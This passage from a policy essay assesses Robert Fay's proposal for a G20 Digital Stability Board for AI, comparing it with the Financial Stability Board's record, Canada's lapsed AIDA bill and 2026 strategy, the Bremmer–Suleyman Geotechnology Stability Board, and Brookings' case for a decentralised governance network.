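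In a critique for CIGI, Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau wrote that the bill lacked substance and left important terms undefined, so nobody could know their rights and obligations until the government wrote regulations. Academics and digital rights advocates interviewed for *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* (Hemmadi, 2023) said that the bill neglected collective harms and that its enforcement was too weak. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, the government had also consulted little before introducing the bill.

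Another criticism was that the department that would have regulated AI also had the job of promoting it. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that the bill's many missed opportunities delayed it until it died. That happened in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament cancelled all unfinished bills.

Standards could have helped with the vagueness by giving companies something definite to follow while the regulations were being drafted. But they would not have affected the conflict of interest, which concerned who enforces the law.

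The government hasn't tried to replace AIDA with another general AI law. Its June 2026 strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, promises new privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate AI models. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault expects targeted rules for particular risks in its analysis, *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expect much the same.

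Two bills followed within weeks. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that one would require social media platforms to ban children under 16 and the other would update privacy law. A new Canadian Digital Safety Commission would oversee both, with the power to issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. McLauchlan (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, quoted AI minister Evan Solomon as saying it would do more than "name and shame". The commission was still a proposal in September 2026. Fay's board would need national regulators like this one to turn its standards into obligations.

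The strategy relies on standards much as Fay recommended, though that doesn't mean he influenced it. The government will renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme, partly to shape global standards and partly to help Canadian firms sell abroad. It will also create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" to help buyers identify trustworthy products. The label's value will depend on the tests behind it. If it certifies only that a company has good procedures, buyers may mistake it for a promise about the product.

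Fay appears to have said nothing in public about AIDA itself. His closest comments came in his interview with Gateway House, before India's G20 presidency began in December 2022. He called AI regulation "chaotic" and said many firms liked it that way because it let them escape scrutiny. He wanted to use standards to establish global rules on data, and thought Canada and India could promote them together.

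The effect on Canada depends largely on who writes those standards. Canada has a vote at ISO but none at CEN or CENELEC. If Canadian firms have to follow European AI standards to sell in Europe, and Ottawa adopts the same standards to save them trouble, Canada will again be following rules it didn't write. *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, a CIGI article by another author, recommends that Canada work with the EU, Japan and Britain while keeping some governance of its own.

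The Canadian government is taking a similar route. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. The alliance is meant to develop shared standards for evaluating AI and to expand to other trusted allies. A group of allies can agree faster than the G20, but its standards wouldn't bind China or the many other countries outside the alliance that Fay wanted to include.

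## Would a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board work for AI?

The FSB has got most large economies to tighten their banking rules without a treaty, which is the best evidence for Fay's model. But its members already had legal power over banks and a common way to measure a bank's strength, and the 2008 crisis had hurt almost all of them. Few governments have similar power over AI developers, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. A similar body for AI could probably coordinate rules and share information, but it would struggle to make countries or companies act against their own interests.

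### The FSB's record

The clearest change concerns banks that governments considered too big to fail. In 2008 governments rescued such banks with public money because their bankruptcy would have spread losses through the financial system. Under a 2015 FSB standard, the most important global banks must have shareholders' money and special debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets needs $180 billion that authorities can wipe out or convert into shares before taxpayers pay anything.

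The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) lists this requirement among the successes. It is the interim report of the review that South Africa requested, which Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led. Regulators from different countries also now meet in crisis management groups to plan for the failure of a large bank. Reforms to privately traded derivatives are nearly complete, and the countries that have not finished account for a small share of the trade.

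Other reforms have stalled, part of what Quarles called "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Basel III, the main set of international rules on bank capital, is not fully in force, and Quarles's report puts its timeline at nearly two decades. Some countries lack the legal powers or funding arrangements to close a failing bank safely. Rules are uneven for investment funds that could face a rush of withdrawals.

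Crypto-assets may be a better comparison for AI than banks because, as with AI, the technology changes fast and companies can choose where to locate. The Financial Stability Board issued a global framework for crypto-assets in 2023. Two years later it found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" in how countries had applied the framework (*Promoting global financial stability*, 2026).

The rules for big banks also faced a hard test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse nearly collapsed. The Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with public guarantees, instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared. Many governments would have tightened bank regulation after 2008 even without the FSB, so it can't take credit for every reform on its list. Its contribution was probably to make national rules more alike than they would otherwise have been.

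Quarles's interim findings don't show whether bank lobbying, changes of government or technical difficulty caused the slowdown, because he left that question for a later stage. The follow-up went to the G20 in October 2026. It assesses whether the FSB designs its policies in a way that helps countries carry them out, according to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

### How it gets results without a treaty

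The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had only 40 secretariat staff in 2025, and its decisions have no legal force. Its influence comes mostly from the finance ministries, central banks and regulators that sit in its plenary. When the governor of the Bank of England agrees to a rule there, the Bank can impose much of it on British banks. The plenary adopts recommendations by consensus, so every member at the time has agreed to them before the FSB asks it to carry them out.

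FSB members must undergo peer reviews. This monitoring makes it harder to forget a promise, but a country can still delay keeping it or refuse. Quarles wrote that the FSB "fully respects the independence of jurisdictions" in deciding when and how to act.

Markets can also add pressure. Lenders lose money when a bank fails, so they have a reason to check whether it meets international standards and to charge it more if it doesn't. Foreign regulators can restrict the bank's branches in their countries. A government that ignores the standards may therefore raise costs for its own banks.

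That pressure would be weaker for AI. A business that buys access to a model cares whether it works and whether it leaks company data. But a criminal could use the same model to attack a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. The developer's customers and investors would lose little unless a court or an insurer made the developer pay.

### Regulators, data and measures of risk

Most countries had a bank regulator long before the FSB existed. But in August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI models, Seers reported for Reuters. The EU has its AI Act, and China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and public chatbots. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has relied largely on voluntary commitments. An American official could therefore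 agree to a rule in the DSB's plenary but have no legal means of imposing it at home.

Fay and Medhora point out that regulators of banks and medicines already see confidential data, which is a good answer to companies that say disclosure would destroy their business. But the Financial Stability Board's experience shows that access can come slowly, even in finance. Authorities still lack the data to judge risks among hedge funds and other financial firms that aren't banks, so the FSB has set up a task force, which Bailey chairs. It is starting with a single test case, the use of borrowed money to trade government bonds.

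An AI regulator would also have a harder job than a bank examiner, who knows roughly how to read a bank's accounts. Even with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, the regulator would have to run experiments to find out what the model can do.

Those experiments don't yet produce anything like a capital ratio. Suppose two laboratories test whether the same model can break into a computer network. One gives it ten minutes and no tools, and the other gives it a full day and hacking software. They could honestly report opposite conclusions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that other people can retrain some models after release. A test result from before release may therefore not describe the version in use a year later.

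Bank regulators used imperfect measures, and some banks that met the international minimum for capital in 2007 failed anyway. Still, regulators could negotiate over a shared number and check whether banks met it. A Digital Stability Board (DSB) could start by getting countries to agree on the conditions for testing AI systems.

### Opponents and the missing crisis

Fay and Medhora also argue that technology companies are not too powerful to regulate. They point out that the FSB delivered its reforms "against powerful vested interests at the firm, national and regional levels", and that its creation drew opposition too. That is true, but the banks were in an unusually weak position because governments had just rescued many of them. AI developers have not needed a comparable rescue, and governments that see AI as a source of growth and military strength have reasons to protect them.

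In their 2021 brief, Fay and Medhora present the pandemic as a shock that should bring governments together, as the 2008 financial crisis did. The comparison is fairly weak, because banks helped cause the financial crisis, whereas the platforms didn't cause COVID-19. Fay and Medhora themselves say the platforms let people keep working, shopping and educating their children. The pandemic showed how much people depended on the platforms, but it gave governments as much reason to encourage the platforms as to restrain them.

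Bailey's recent warnings describe something closer to a common threat. He considers AI's effect on cyberattacks the most immediate concern for the financial system. In a letter quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026), he wrote that the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, "will not respect national borders". The Financial Stability Board (2026), in a press release on the letter, also called on authorities to support safe and responsible release of models. But a warning from central bankers puts much less pressure on politicians than a crisis in which voters have already lost their jobs, and the slowdown that Quarles found suggests that even the pressure from a crisis fades.

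### The Geotechnology Stability Board

The best-known similar proposal came in August 2023 from Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), they suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" of technical experts, supported by national regulators and standards bodies. The board would try to prevent AI crises and respond to any that happened.

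Fay had proposed the DSB four years earlier, but Bremmer and Suleyman don't mention him or his board. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page summary of the plan, doesn't either. The FSB is an obvious precedent for anyone who wants international coordination without a treaty, so the two ideas may well have arisen independently.

Bremmer and Suleyman worry more than Fay does about weapons, runaway systems and conflict between states. They would divide the work, most of which Fay gives to one body, among three: a scientific panel to establish the facts, an arms-control arrangement to limit competition between the United States and China, and the stability board to handle crises. Companies would sign the agreements alongside governments, but governments would keep a final veto.

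| | Digital Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main concern | Platforms' power and fragmented rules for data and AI | AI crises that threaten relations between states |
| Role of companies | Join discussions and working groups; undergo peer review | Direct contact with the board; sign international agreements |
| Strongest power | Publish findings and report to the G20 | Take down an extremely dangerous model, or direct national authorities to do so |

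The power to take down a model goes far beyond the FSB's powers. The FSB can't order banks or national regulators to do anything. Governments would probably have to pass new laws, and perhaps sign a treaty, before an international body could remove software from a company's servers. The body might also act too late. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves note that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked online within days of its release, and nobody can recall every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

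The case for such a body depends on the great powers cooperating over AI as they do over finance. According to Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), financial oversight works "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises its importance. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* cites the FSB as an example of the United States, China and Europe working together despite their conflicts.

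The United States and China still work together in the FSB, but geopolitics affects it too. Russia, a member, has agreed not to take part in meetings at present. The two powers' incentives in AI also differ from those in finance. If a large Chinese bank collapsed, American banks would suffer, so Washington has a selfish reason to want Chinese banks to be safe. With AI, Bremmer and Suleyman write, both governments believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Each might welcome a safety rule that slowed the other down but resist the same rule at home.

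Kerry and colleagues judged in February 2025 that cooperation between the United States and China was "tentative and narrow". It has since widened somewhat. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. These talks could make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely, but they leave out the EU and the billions of people outside the data realms, whom Fay wanted to bring in.

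### How much can national rules differ?

The FSB has shown that some of the national variation Fay would allow is workable. Most of the largest banks had to reach the 18% loss-absorbing requirement by 2022, but those based in emerging economies, in practice the big Chinese banks, had until 2028. Everyone knew the requirement and the deadlines, so a reviewer could check whether a bank had met them.

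Some AI rules could work the same way. China requires labels on deepfakes and the EU's AI Act has a similar provision, so a board could ask both to use compatible labels and then test whether software recognises them. Content rules are much less promising. China also requires AI-generated text to agree with Communist Party doctrine, according to Kerry and colleagues. If the board told members to prevent "harmful" output but let each define harm by its own values, China could censor criticism of the party, the United States could do almost nothing, and both would pass their peer reviews.

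Even with national variation, there is therefore still something to enforce when the members agree on a minimum requirement and a way to test for it. On the subjects where they disagree most, they would share little more than a vocabulary.

Bremmer and Suleyman raise a more serious problem for powerful models, arguing that the worst-governed country or company determines how safe everyone is. Suppose 24 of a board's 25 member countries require developers to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, and the last doesn't. In banking, 24 sound systems would be a good result, and regulators could limit their banks' dealings with the 25th country. But if a developer in that country publishes a dangerous model, people in all 25 countries can download it.

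Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced AI models, so a strict agreement among those countries would cover most of the danger for a while. It would become less effective as the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell. It would also resemble a club of AI powers more than Fay's broad, inclusive board.

### One new institution or a network?

Fay and Medhora want a new body because the IMF, the World Bank and similar institutions "have their hands full" and, even together, don't cover the whole range of digital issues. They argue that reform will stay piecemeal if governments leave it to existing organisations. They also think creating an institution would signal how seriously governments take the problem.

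Kerry and colleagues, writing for the American think tank Brookings, defend much of what Fay and Medhora criticise. They think a central body would be premature because nobody knows how AI will develop or which rules will work. A network of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers can try several approaches at once. If one forum gets stuck, others can continue, whereas bureaucracy and geopolitical rivalry could slow a large central organisation.

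Their best example is the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. After ChatGPT appeared, American and European officials agreed to develop a code of conduct, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers. These became the basis for the principles and code that the G7 adopted in late 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting the process. All this took less than two years, and a new organisation would probably have needed longer just to hire staff and agree on voting rules.

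Speed was possible partly because the commitments were voluntary and the first participants had similar interests. Kerry and colleagues accept that poorer countries need a larger role. They also compare AI governance with that of the internet, which has no central authority, and admit that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet afterwards. This is an awkward precedent for AI, whose mistakes might be harder to repair. Brookings and its partner, the Centre for European Policy Studies, disclose donations from large technology companies and say that donors don't influence their findings. The argument should be judged on its merits, but a loose network does suit companies that don't want a strong regulator.

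Kerry and colleagues disagree with Fay less than it first appears. They argue mainly against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and they don't discuss Fay's Digital Stability Board (DSB). The Financial Stability Board is itself the centre of a network, and it leaves most detailed standards to specialist bodies and enforcement to governments. Much of what Kerry and colleagues recommend would be compatible with a small DSB that worked the same way, but not with one that tried to write the rules for everything from election integrity to model safety.

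### What became of the DSB, and who does its work now?

The G20 has not created the board. The known public support for it comes from think tanks and former officials, for example in the 2022 CERRE report. It is unclear whether any government ever formally proposed the board, because officials prepare much of the G20's agenda in private.

Governments have shown limited enthusiasm for a similar body at the United Nations. An advisory body to the secretary-general proposed a new UN office to coordinate AI standards, which is close to the first job Fay would give the DSB. According to Kerry and colleagues, the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not take up the proposal and instead called on existing standards organisations to collaborate.

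The G20 has meanwhile used the FSB itself for AI in finance. At the request of the American presidency, the FSB completed 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, which financial firms "should consider" (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). Although the presidency wanted fewer regulatory burdens, it was willing to ask an existing body for voluntary guidance in one industry.

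Other organisations now do parts of all five of the DSB's tasks.

| Fay's task for the DSB | Who does part of it now | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate rules and standards | G7 Hiroshima process; OECD; international standards bodies | Anyone with a mandate to settle conflicts between them |
| Monitor whether commitments are kept | OECD, through companies' reports on the Hiroshima code | Regular peer review of governments; independent checks of what companies report |
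| Assess risks | UN scientific panel; national AI safety institutes; the FSB within finance | An international right to obtain companies' data |
| Try out new forms of governance | National regulators, including through sandboxes under the EU's AI Act | A routine way to compare results across countries |
| Help other organisations and countries with few specialists | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance; OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Dependable funding |

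The UN comes closest to Fay's aim of including everyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is open to all member states. Neither can require a company to hand over data or a government to change its laws. The OECD has more experience of comparing national policies. In 2024 it partnered with the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments and experts. The combined body has 44 participating governments, more than the G7 but still a minority of the world's countries.

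A DSB may be most useful for organizing peer reviews of governments, which existing bodies don't do. Companies report their own practices through the OECD's system, and the UN panel examines the science. Neither regularly checks whether a country that promised to test advanced models has hired the testers, passed the necessary law and looked at any models. The FSB does this kind of checking for banks. The reviews could begin without a treaty or access to secret algorithms, but governments would have to be willing to let others examine them.
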